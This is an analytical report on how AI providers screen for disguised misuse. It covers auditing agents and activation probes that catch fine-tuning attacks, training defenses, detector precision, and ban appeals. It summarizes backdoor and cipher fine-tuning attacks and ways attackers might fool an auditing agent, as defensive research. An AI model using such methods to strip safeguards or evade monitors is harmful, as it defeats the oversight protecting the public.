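Investigations also affect people who have done nothing dangerous. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the scientists' names in its biological cases because it doesn't claim they intended harm, and naming them could put them at risk. When Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded requests, Anthropic received private information, including working passwords for a Russian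 government database, from people who had never chosen to use Claude.

Customers with zero data retention are harder to monitor because the provider can't look back for repeated wording or a project spread over several conversations. The platform for life-science researchers used such a service to hide what its users were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts it found, those users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same privacy protection. Anthropic concludes that offering advanced biological capabilities safely requires some data retention, as well as evidence about the customer and the institution. OpenAI's proposed system, which compares conversations without giving OpenAI the text, might reduce the loss of privacy.

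A reseller account's mix of customers can also hide a brief task that deserves attention. In one of the biological cases, an account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. One customer used it for about an hour to write a grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Monitoring based on the account's average behavior could easily miss that hour.

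Unauthorized resale is itself a reason for a ban, so a provider doesn't have to identify every customer behind a reseller. The mix of customers' requests may even help expose the reseller, since a dozen unrelated projects on a supposedly individual account are suspicious. But an approved business with many end users can produce the same pattern, so the provider needs that business to identify which user sent each request.

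When someone steals a customer's key, the account carries both honest and dishonest requests without the customer's knowledge. The political hacker's requests arrived alongside those of the keys' real owners, so banning the accounts would have punished the victims. Canceling a stolen key is fairer, but it stops the owner's software until somebody installs a new key.

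## Can a disguised fine-tuning request be caught before release?

A fine-tuning customer gives the provider more to inspect than one who only sends requests. Before anyone uses the new model, the provider has the training data, the original model and the new model to examine. It also has time to run checks, because a customer already waiting for a training job will hardly notice a few more minutes. But if a disguised customer's job passes, that customer may get a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

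### The usual checks

Providers can filter the training data for harmful content, test the finished model with harmful questions, and monitor the requests customers later send to it. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models of the GPT-4 generation, the company's data filter and its simulated conversation with the finished model both check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Customers can't change the thresholds. None of these four categories obviously covers malware or fraud, but OpenAI's 13 categories include advice on how to commit illegal acts.

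A dataset can weaken a model's safeguards even if every item in it looks harmless, so the data filter can miss it. The test of the finished model can also fail, because some harmful models answer ordinary test questions safely and misbehave only when a request takes a particular form.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation filter on the data behind eight known attacks. The filter flagged nothing in most of the datasets. The two with the most flags contained text from an ordinary public dataset, in which the filter flags 10.75% of the examples. In one of those two, it flagged none of the examples that made the dataset harmful. The researchers also trained one of their benign models on the public dataset, so a provider that rejected any file with many flags would have rejected a benign job and accepted most of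 the attacks.

Real customers have reported similar problems. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked Microsoft for help after its data check rejected violent examples that her organization needed to train a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organization to change its content filters, but the approval didn't cover training data. In the OpenAI forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer says they removed everything that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged, but the fine-tuning service still rejected the file as unsafe. Another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, concerns a dataset that first produced a model that passed and later, with the same settings, one that failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. These are individual complaints, so they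 don't show how often false positives occur.

### An agent that investigates the job

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent, an AI agent that inspects a fine-tuning job and scores its risk. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They didn't use the larger Opus 4 because its own safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material. The agent could use these tools in any order:

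- It could read individual training examples.
- It could request a summary of the whole dataset, written by a smaller model that had read all of it in chunks.
- It could put the same question to the original model and the fine-tuned one.
- It could run a standard test of 330 harmful requests.
- It could adapt that test to the form of request that the training data suggested.
- It could write and run computer code.

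The agent's main advantage over a filter is that it can form a suspicion from the data and then test it on the models. In one audit, it worked out a secret code from three training examples and used it to ask both models a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same code, which the agent decoded. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10 and the evidence for it.

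The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful models and five honest ones. They had trained all 13 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose checks the harmful models had evaded. The attacks came from published research and included secret codes and harmful behavior that appears only after a trigger phrase. The researchers had trained the honest models on two general collections of questions and answers, a set of protein and disease data, texts in Kashmiri, and examples of insecure code meant for teaching. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of honest ones.

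The table gives the share of harmful audits that the agent flagged when the researchers set the threshold for a given false positive rate. As in the tests of split tasks, the AUC measures how well the scores separate harmful audits from honest ones.

| Tools | Detection with no false positives | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
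| Reading the data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Reading the data, questioning both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
| Ten pooled audits, reading and questioning only | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

In the best-known result, the agent achieved a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 23.1% from reading the data alone. With all the tools, it caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time and could often explain how the attack worked. It had the most trouble with an attack whose data contained no visible hint of harm.

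The researchers also pooled audits by having ten agents audit the same job separately. Another agent then read their conclusions, with access to their full records, and investigated further before giving the final score. When the agents could only read the training data and question both models, pooling caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false positives. A single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%. Separate audits of the same model often gave different scores, so pooling probably helped by stopping one agent's mistake from deciding the result.

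### How much depends on one honest audit

With all the tools and a threshold of 9, the agent caught 90 of the 160 harmful audits (56%) and wrongly flagged one of the 100 honest ones, a false positive rate of 1%. With a threshold high enough to avoid that error, it would have caught only ten of the harmful audits (6%).

The table has another sign of this instability. At a 1% false positive rate, detection is 56.2% when the agent can run code and 4.2% when it can't. But at a 5% false positive rate the two detection rates are almost equal, and the AUC is 0.811 in both cases. The gap at 1% probably comes from one or two honest audits landing on different sides of the threshold, rather than from running code.

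If the 100 honest audits were independent, one error would be compatible with a true false positive rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. They weren't independent, because they covered only five models, and 20 audits of the same model will tend to find the same things. Five models also can't represent the range of jobs a real provider would receive from lawyers, game studios, hospitals and many others. The researchers set the threshold of 9 on the same audits they used to measure detection, so it might produce more false positives on new jobs.

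Pooling looks more reliable, since its detection rate barely changes between zero and 1% false positives. I would give that result more weight than the 56.2%. But it comes from the same five honest models, and even zero errors in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true error rate of about 3%.

The detection rate has a similar problem because it gives eight attacks equal weight, though nobody knows which ones real customers would use. A capable attacker would avoid those that the agent catches easily. The attacks were also public. Egler and colleagues think the agent gave some of its highest scores to models with a hidden trigger partly because Claude's training data probably included descriptions of such attacks. The agent wouldn't have that advantage against an unpublished attack.

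### Honest models that look dangerous

Some of the agent's high scores for honest models were reasonable. The model trained on Kashmiri texts sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very coherent or useful. The insecure code was meant for teaching, but a criminal might be able to use it. The agent also gave high scores to the model trained on protein and disease data because it thought the data taught false medical information.

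These flags are mistakes if the provider is looking for disguised customers, because the customers had done nothing dishonest. But if the provider wants to avoid releasing unsafe models, some of the flags are correct, since honest training can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. A provider could block an unsafe model without accusing the customer. OpenAI does something like this when it tells customers which safety categories a model failed, so they can change the data and try again.

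Better auditors won't necessarily solve the problem. Egler and colleagues found that with more tools the agent discovered more weaknesses in honest customers' models, and they point out that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a harmless model by itself. That may be why the AUC was lower when the agent had all the tools than when it only read the data. Models much stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 are now available and would probably catch more attacks, but they might also find more faults in honest customers' models.

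### What an attacker could do about an audit

Egler and colleagues expect attackers to adapt. Attackers might make data that the agent can't understand, try to distract it, or try to persuade it that the job is harmless. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They conclude that attackers could still evade the detector often and that it needs more work before providers can rely on it.

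A disguised customer can also try again. If each job had a 56.2% chance of being caught, the earlier formula for the cost of re-entry implies that an attacker would need about 2.3 jobs on average to get one through. At the average of $120 per job that the researchers paid, that comes to roughly $270, plus the cost of any new accounts. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its safety checks, which is fair to honest customers but makes another attempt cheaper. Blocking the model is therefore probably less useful than investigating the account that asked for it.

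Cost is less of an obstacle for the provider. An audit that involved reading the data and questioning both models took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the cost of the average training job. Ten audits and a final one would cost at least $11, or about 9%. The percentage would be higher for small jobs, which cost less. A provider could audit every job once and use the pooled method only on those with suspicious scores, but any harmful job that the first audit scored as safe would not be audited again.

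### Detectors that look inside the model

A provider can train a detector for one kind of attack instead of building a general investigator. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, did this for models that have learned to exchange harmful requests and answers in a secret code. A content filter receives only the coded text, but the fine-tuned model has to decode the request to answer it, so its internal activity may show that the request is harmful.

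The researchers trained a probe, like the one in Anthropic's weapons filter, on the activations of fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Four of these versions were ordinary fine-tuned models and four had learned codes. The researchers then tested the probe on new requests, including some in three codes absent from its training data, and compared it with OpenAI's moderation filter, a 2024 version of Claude told to watch for codes, and the fine-tuned model itself, asked whether the request was harmful.

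| Monitor | Lowest accuracy on the four codes in the probe's training | Accuracy on the three other codes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |
| Claude | 45.8% | 80.7% to 100% |
| The fine-tuned model | 87.4% | 88.5% to 99.7% |
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% to 99.5% |

The fine-tuned model did fairly well, but a provider can't trust its answers, because an attacker could train it to call harmful requests harmless. Claude was perfect on five of the seven codes but missed more than half of the harmful requests in another, so a provider that tested it only on the easy codes would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

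The probe's 97% to 100% and the auditing agent's 56% measure performance on different tasks. The agent judged whether a whole job was malicious before release. The probe judges each request after the provider has released the model, so it can block a harmful answer but doesn't keep the model from reaching the customer. The probe also had to recognize only one kind of attack, and its training included examples of that kind.

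It is less clear how well the probe would do on a new kind of attack, because the three unseen codes weren't very different from the familiar ones. Two belonged to the same families as codes in the training set. The third counted as a new family, but like several of the others it was a simple substitution code. A probe trained only on plain text was poor at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar codes, and adding a single family of codes to its training made it much better. This suggests that a provider that has seen one such attack would be better able to catch variations on it, but that the first attack of a really new kind could get through.

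The test also contained no harmless requests written in secret code. A probe that flagged everything in code would have scored perfectly on the coded requests, so the high accuracy doesn't prove the probe could tell harmful ones from harmless ones. This may not matter much in practice, since few honest customers write in secret code, but some use unusual data formats or rare languages that such a probe might also flag.

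Youstra and colleagues didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid it. They found at least 100 separate patterns in the model's activations that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and warn that a probe relying on one pattern could miss harm that shows up in another. They also left two more complex codes out of the test because the model couldn't learn to use them. They expect future models to manage harder codes, so a detector that works on today's models may need retraining for later ones.

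*CANARY* (2026) applies a similar idea before release. It looks for traces of harmful training in a finished model's internal activity, on the theory that these appear before the model starts giving harmful answers. It doesn't need labeled examples of attacks, so it could help detect new kinds of attack. An auditing agent could also use a detector like this, and Egler and colleagues suggest adding probes to theirs.

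### Training that limits the damage

A provider can also try to make fine-tuning safer without working out who is malicious. It can prepare the original model so that harmful examples have less effect, change the training method, or repair the model afterwards. If this worked perfectly, the provider could accept a disguised customer's data without accusing anyone and still get a safe model. But it wouldn't learn which customers to investigate.

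*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two approaches. Training adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from those in the data. Before the customer's data arrives, Antibody adjusts the model so that small changes hardly reduce its loss on harmful answers, which gives harmful examples little influence at the start of fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, it gives less weight to examples that look harmful and more to the others.

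The second step still depends on recognizing suspicious examples, even if only roughly. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that preparing the model beforehand may not be enough on its own if the later training is long or changes the model a lot.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, change only the fine-tuning step. A language model contains many "attention heads", which determine how much each token draws on the others. Heads often direct a lot of attention to a single token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head *h*, Liu and colleagues measure how much attention goes to the sink when the model processes harmful answers, and subtract the amount for refusals. They call the difference *d*ₕ. As the share of harmful training data rises, more heads have a positive difference. The method therefore discourages positive differences by minimizing

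*f*(*w*) + λ · (average of max(0, *d*ₕ) over all heads),

where *f*(*w*) is the ordinary training loss for a model with parameters *w*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The provider calculates *d*ₕ from its own collection of harmful answers and refusals, so it doesn't have to find the harmful items in the customer's file.

Liu and colleagues tested Surgery on three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer after fine-tuning. On average, that share was 5.46 to 11.42 percentage points lower with Surgery than with six earlier defenses, and the models did about as well on the customer's task.

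That is a useful reduction, but unsafe answers probably remained fairly common. In one comparison where 10% of the training data was harmful, a model with ordinary fine-tuning answered 27.6% of harmful requests unsafely. Lisa, the earlier defense that came closest to Surgery on average, lowered that to 14.8%. A further drop of five or six points would still leave roughly one unsafe answer in eleven. Even with no harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered 15.1% of harmful requests unsafely.

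The attacks in this test were also easier to recognize than a disguised customer's data would be, because the researchers mixed openly harmful examples with ordinary ones. A content filter would probably have caught many of the harmful examples. The method may also work on disguised data, since it doesn't inspect individual items, but this test doesn't show that. Data written in a secret code, for example, might affect the attention heads differently from the plainly harmful answers in the provider's collection.

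Some of the other evidence for this approach is much weaker. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined two earlier defenses and found a trade-off on Llama 2, an old model with 7 billion parameters. The combination produced the least harmful content, but one of the two defenses alone preserved more refusals. Even the best version refused only five of ten harmful requests after the attack. The researchers ran each setting once and describe the trade-off only as a pattern they observed.

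### Which services are still open

Egler and colleagues ran their experiment on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which will close fully on January 6, 2027. Since July 2, the service has accepted new jobs only from organizations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 14, 2027, OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with any fine-tuned models built on them. A customer who starts a job on the last possible day will therefore have little more than a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity.

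Tessl reports that OpenAI explained the closure to developers by saying that its newest models reduce the need for fine-tuning. The closure therefore doesn't seem to be an admission that the checks had failed. It will still remove fine-tuning as a way to weaken OpenAI's models, except where customers can fine-tune them through another company.

Microsoft is one such company, and it was still expanding its service in April 2026, when it made training for OpenAI's o4-mini model available from more than 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026). It sells fine-tuning in two forms, which its *fine tuning overview* calls serverless and managed compute. Its published safety checks for OpenAI's models run automatically as part of each fine-tuning job. Other companies have also offered fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues cite 2024 pages on services for fine-tuning Google's Gemini and, through Amazon, Anthropic's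 Claude 3 Haiku. Nguyen and colleagues name the French company Mistral.

Microsoft says its safety evaluation doesn't store the training data and keeps only the verdict on whether customers may deploy the model. That protects confidential data but, as with deleted conversations, makes it harder to recheck old jobs for a newly discovered kind of attack. Microsoft could still test any finished models that customers haven't deleted.

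## How many honest customers are stopped for each disguised one?

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest customers can still stop many more honest customers than disguised ones, because honest customers usually far outnumber them. The ratio depends on the share of customers who are disguised, which AI providers don't publish and may not know.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose that a share *b* of all cases violate the policy, and that a detector has a detection rate *t* and a false positive rate *f*. It correctly flags a share *bt* of all cases and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*)*f*. Its precision is therefore

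*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this calculation to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. His example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one innocent record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, its precision would be 2%. Precision depends much less on the detection rate. At the lower false positive rate, a detector that caught 70% of the intrusive records would still have a precision of 58%.

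Low precision can also lead people to ignore a detector. Axelsson cites research on alarms in power stations, mills and ships suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He knew of no such experiments in computer security.

The same calculation applies to the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built, which caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a 1% false positive rate, in a test with only five honest models. If those rates held for 10,000 real jobs, the results would depend heavily on how many were disguised:

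| Disguised jobs in 10,000 | Disguised jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Precision | Honest jobs flagged for each disguised one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% | 178 |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 5% | 18 |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% | 0.2 |

With ten disguised jobs, an agent that caught all of them would raise precision only to 9%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 10%.

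In the experiment, an agent that could read the data, question both models and request summaries caught 41.9% of the harmful jobs, with no false alarms in 100 honest audits. Its true false positive rate could still be about 3%, which would give a precision of only 12% with 100 disguised jobs among 9,900 honest ones. To reach 95% precision, the agent would need a false positive rate of about 0.03%, or three of those honest jobs. That rate would be hard to verify, because a provider would have to audit about 10,000 honest jobs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it was that low.

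A low false positive rate per request can still mean a high rate per customer. Anthropic's weapons filter refuses about 0.05% of requests. If a provider banned every account after one refusal, an honest customer who sent 2,000 requests would have about a 63% chance of losing the account, assuming that refusals fell at random. But they fall mostly on specialists. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's early-2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26% of those in a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, but a provider that counted refusals against an account would still need to allow for the customer's field.

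### How certain should a provider be?

Precision alone doesn't tell a provider when to act, because a wrongful ban and a missed violator can do very different amounts of harm. Let *C*_fp be the cost of a wrongful ban and *C*_fn the cost of a missed violator. If the chance that a customer is disguised is *p*, a ban has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_fp, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pC*_fn. The ban is the better choice when *p* is greater than

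*C*_fp / (*C*_fp + *C*_fn).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. With his example costs, a bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 23%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. An AI provider could likewise act on weaker evidence when an account has access to more dangerous capabilities.

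Meta's rule of banning advertisers only when it is 95% certain of fraud implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraud, since 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. That could be reasonable for an advertiser who exaggerates the quality of a cheap product, because each sale does little harm and a wrongful ban might ruin an honest shop. It is much harder to defend for serious fraud. Horwitz (2025) describes a former Canadian army officer who lost C$40,000 to a scammer using a friend's hacked Facebook account. That scammer wasn't an advertiser, but if a fraudulent advertiser did as much damage to one person, a wrongful ban would have to do C$760,000 of harm to justify the 95% threshold. A company that counted only its own losses might still choose that threshold, because the losses from missed fraud fall on the victim.

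For rare, severe harm, the formula gives a very low threshold. If helping someone build a biological weapon were 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful ban, a provider should ban at a probability of about 0.1%. But a flag may not raise the probability that high. Suppose that one customer in a million wants such a weapon, and that the detector has the auditing agent's error rates. A flagged customer would have only about a 0.006% chance of being dangerous, so a ban would make sense only if missing a dangerous customer were about 18,000 times as harmful as a wrongful ban. That is conceivable for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Refusing a single answer harms an honest customer much less than a ban does, so a provider can reasonably refuse on evidence far too weak to justify closing the account.

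The formula also assumes that a score of 95% really means a 95% chance. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, warn that some classifiers rank cases well without estimating probabilities accurately. For those classifiers, they describe a method that tries different thresholds on known cases and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

An unrealistic base rate in the training data can also produce misleading scores, and Elkan shows how to correct for it. Suppose half the customers in a detector's training data were disguised, and the detector gives a new customer a score of 95%. If only 1% of real customers are disguised, and nothing else differs from the training data, this customer has about a 16% chance of being disguised.

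### Checking in stages

A provider can get much higher precision by using an inexpensive check to choose which jobs get a better one. The next table uses invented error rates for 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are disguised. Each stage examines only the jobs that the previous one flagged.

| Stage | Detection rate | False positive rate | Disguised jobs still flagged | Honest jobs still flagged | Precision |
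|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap automatic flag | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Independent second check | 80% | 2% | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| Human review | 90% | 10% | 65 | 1 | 98% |

The human reviewers read 82 jobs instead of 585, and only about one honest customer loses a job. However, 35 disguised jobs get through, because any single stage can clear a job.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, explains why this works. A stage's detection rate divided by its false positive rate measures how strongly its flag indicates a violation, and these ratios can be multiplied if the stages are independent. The ratios in the table are 18, 40 and 9, so when all three stages flag a customer, odds of a violation that started at 1 to 99 become about 65 to 1.

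The multiplication is wrong when the stages tend to make the same mistakes. According to *Agentic Security*, two checks that use the same family of model with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second check in the table repeated half of the first one's false alarms and judged the rest independently, about 252 honest jobs would remain flagged instead of 10, and precision would be 22% instead of 88%. If it repeated all of them, it would clear none of the honest jobs that the first check flagged.

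Shared misses cause a different problem. A provider worried about severe harm might stop a job when either check flags it, even though this would flag about 7% of honest jobs. If the checks' errors were independent, together they would miss only 2% of disguised jobs. If the second check also missed every disguised job that the first missed, they would miss 10%.

This could matter at Anthropic, whose classifiers are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). They don't necessarily make the same mistakes, as the two detectors in Anthropic's weapons filter show. But a payment record, or a call to the company that supposedly authorized a security test, is more likely to expose an error than another Claude model reading the same text. Human reviewers will also repeat the classifier's mistakes if they read only its summary.

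A provider doesn't have to choose between a ban and doing nothing. It can ask the customer for more information or temporarily limit the account, much as Meta charges suspected fraudsters more when it isn't certain enough to ban them. Here are some invented costs, in arbitrary units:

| Response | Cost to an honest customer | Harm prevented if the customer is disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 10 | 200 |
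| Temporary limit | 50 | 500 |
| Ban | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If a ban were the only option, the provider should use it when the chance of a violation is above 50%. If milder responses are also available, it should request information above about 5%, impose a limit above about 12%, and ban only above about 66%. The milder responses raise the threshold for a ban because they prevent part of the harm while burdening honest customers much less.

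In the earlier example with ten disguised fine-tuning jobs, a flagged job had about a 5% chance of being disguised. With these costs, that would barely justify asking the customer a question. Asking is also only worthwhile if the provider can check the answer.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

AI providers publish very little about how often they ban honest customers, but Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals. The table uses Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) for 2024, and the January and July editions of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) for the later periods.

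| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans increased nearly eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while successful appeals increased about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become better at correcting them. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by product or by reason for the ban. The totals also don't show how many people lost an account after a passport check, as the users in Meduza's article say they did.

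The share of bans that were wrong is probably higher than 0.37%, because about 96% of banned accounts didn't appeal. Many of those were probably fraudulent accounts whose owners opened new ones, but some honest customers will have given up. If unappealed bans were wrong at the same rate that Anthropic overturned appealed ones, it would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months. The true number is probably well below that, since honest customers have more reason to appeal, but Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals.

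OpenAI's European suspension totals are also difficult to use, because they can include customers who never lost access. The company says in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* that it counts some warnings as suspensions.

Social media companies reverse a much larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 42% of user appeals in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to its *Appeals by Reporters*. Both figures combine decisions about accounts with decisions about individual posts, which are easier to recheck. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it is less willing to admit them.

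Independent review would help to settle this, but only if reviewers can see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that hears complaints from social media users in the EU. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that by March 2026 it had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions, but platforms had supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases it could examine. Those cases may not be typical, because the platforms were able and willing to document them.

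When a platform doesn't supply the content, the Appeals Centre may decide for the user by default. Across all types of dispute, it overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine. Counting the defaults would raise the rate to 88%, but that figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to supply the content. The rulings aren't binding, and they took 65 days on average, a long time for a business that depends on its account.

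An appeal can fail to protect customers if the same kind of system handles both the ban and the review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report about an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged its accounts for fraud, used an automated process to reject the owner's appeal a week later, and said she couldn't ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals. Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about.

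Another of those cases shows that a ban can be wrong even if the detector is right. Hackers took over the accounts of a woman who runs a Juneteenth group, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the detector identified it correctly, but Meta still punished the victim. A ban over a stolen API key would punish the key's owner in much the same way.

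Meta also estimates its precision, which most companies don't. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in 12 is a mistake. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had presented a similar error rate as less than 0.1% of all content. The two figures are consistent because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post. But people post hundreds of billions of times a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrongful removals. The error rate can also change suddenly. Meta disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025.

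Meta's precision figures cover posts, not accounts. An AI provider could estimate the precision of its bans by having independent investigators review a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. For a ban over dual-use requests, investigators would need to find out what the customer was really doing, so a small sample checked thoroughly would be more useful than a large one checked by another classifier.

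## Where does screening fail however good the detector?

Better detectors could avoid many of the errors described so far. But even a detector that made the best possible use of everything it received would make some errors, because honest and disguised customers sometimes submit the same things. Other misuse happens where no provider can see it.

### The smallest possible error

The size of the unavoidable error depends on how much disguised customers' submissions differ from honest customers' submissions. Statisticians measure this difference with the total variation distance. For any set of possible submissions, there is a gap between the chance that a disguised customer's submission falls in the set and the chance that an honest customer's does. The distance is the largest such gap across all sets. It is 0 if both groups submit the same things equally often, and 1 if they never submit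 the same thing.

For every detector,

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance,

where the miss rate is the share of disguised cases that the detector doesn't flag. The proof is short. The submissions that a detector flags form a set, so its detection rate minus its false positive rate can't be larger than the distance. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this bound for detectors of AI-written text. They note that a detector can always reach it by flagging whatever is more likely to come from one group than from the other.

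In this invented example, customers send three kinds of request, and the wording gives no further clue:

| Request | Share of honest customers' requests | Share of disguised customers' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a program | 70% | 10% |
| Find weaknesses in a program | 20% | 20% |
| Exploit a weakness | 10% | 70% |

The largest gap is for exploit requests, which make up 70% of disguised requests and 10% of honest ones. The distance is therefore 0.6, so the two error rates add up to at least 40% whatever rule the provider uses. A provider that flags only exploit requests wrongly flags 10% of honest requests and misses 30% of disguised ones. If it also flags searches for weaknesses, it wrongly flags 30% of honest requests and misses 10% of disguised ones.

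A provider that wants very few false alarms may do much worse than the bound suggests. At a false positive rate of 1%, the bound allows a detection rate of up to 61%. In this example, though, the provider would have to flag one exploit request in ten at random to stay at 1%, which would catch only 7% of disguised requests.

Nobody knows the distance between harmful and honest submissions from real AI customers, because nobody knows what the undetected harmful customers submit. A test can only establish a minimum distance. If the auditing agent's 56.2% detection rate and 1% false positive rate are accurate, the harmful and honest fine-tuning jobs in that test were at least 0.55 apart. A better detector might have shown a larger distance, so a poor result from one detector doesn't prove that no detector could work.

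More evidence can increase the distance between the two groups. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that extra information can't make the best possible detector worse but may not make it better. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, as independent samples from one source accumulate, the distance approaches 1 unless the two groups are identical. In the example, the smallest possible total error falls from 0.40 with one request per customer to 0.28 with two and about 0.08 with five. But real requests aren't independent, and a disguised customer can choose them with the provider's records in mind. If both groups send exactly the same mixture of requests, a longer history doesn't help.

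A provider can also gather new evidence. Schnell contrasts a detector that judges a finished essay with an examiner who can question the student about it, choosing each question based on the last answer. Similarly, a provider can ask a customer who claims to be a penetration tester which company authorized the work, then contact that company. Its reply will probably help distinguish real testers from impostors, even though their original requests look the same.

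### What the impossibility proofs assume

Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that no detector can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus, which he defined as a program that can copy itself into others. If such a detector existed, somebody could write a program that ran the detector on itself and spread only if the detector classified it as harmless, so either answer would be wrong.

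This rules out a detector that is right about every conceivable program, but it doesn't limit how well a detector can do on the programs people actually write. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, although every detector can be evaded by some virus. He suggested accepting some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, draws the practical lesson that detection can still be useful even though perfect detection is impossible.

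Cohen also saw a problem much like that of dual-use requests. A virus uses the same computer services as ordinary programs, so a detector that monitors behavior needs a definition of legitimate use. By Cohen's definition of a virus, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) is one when it compiles a new version of itself.

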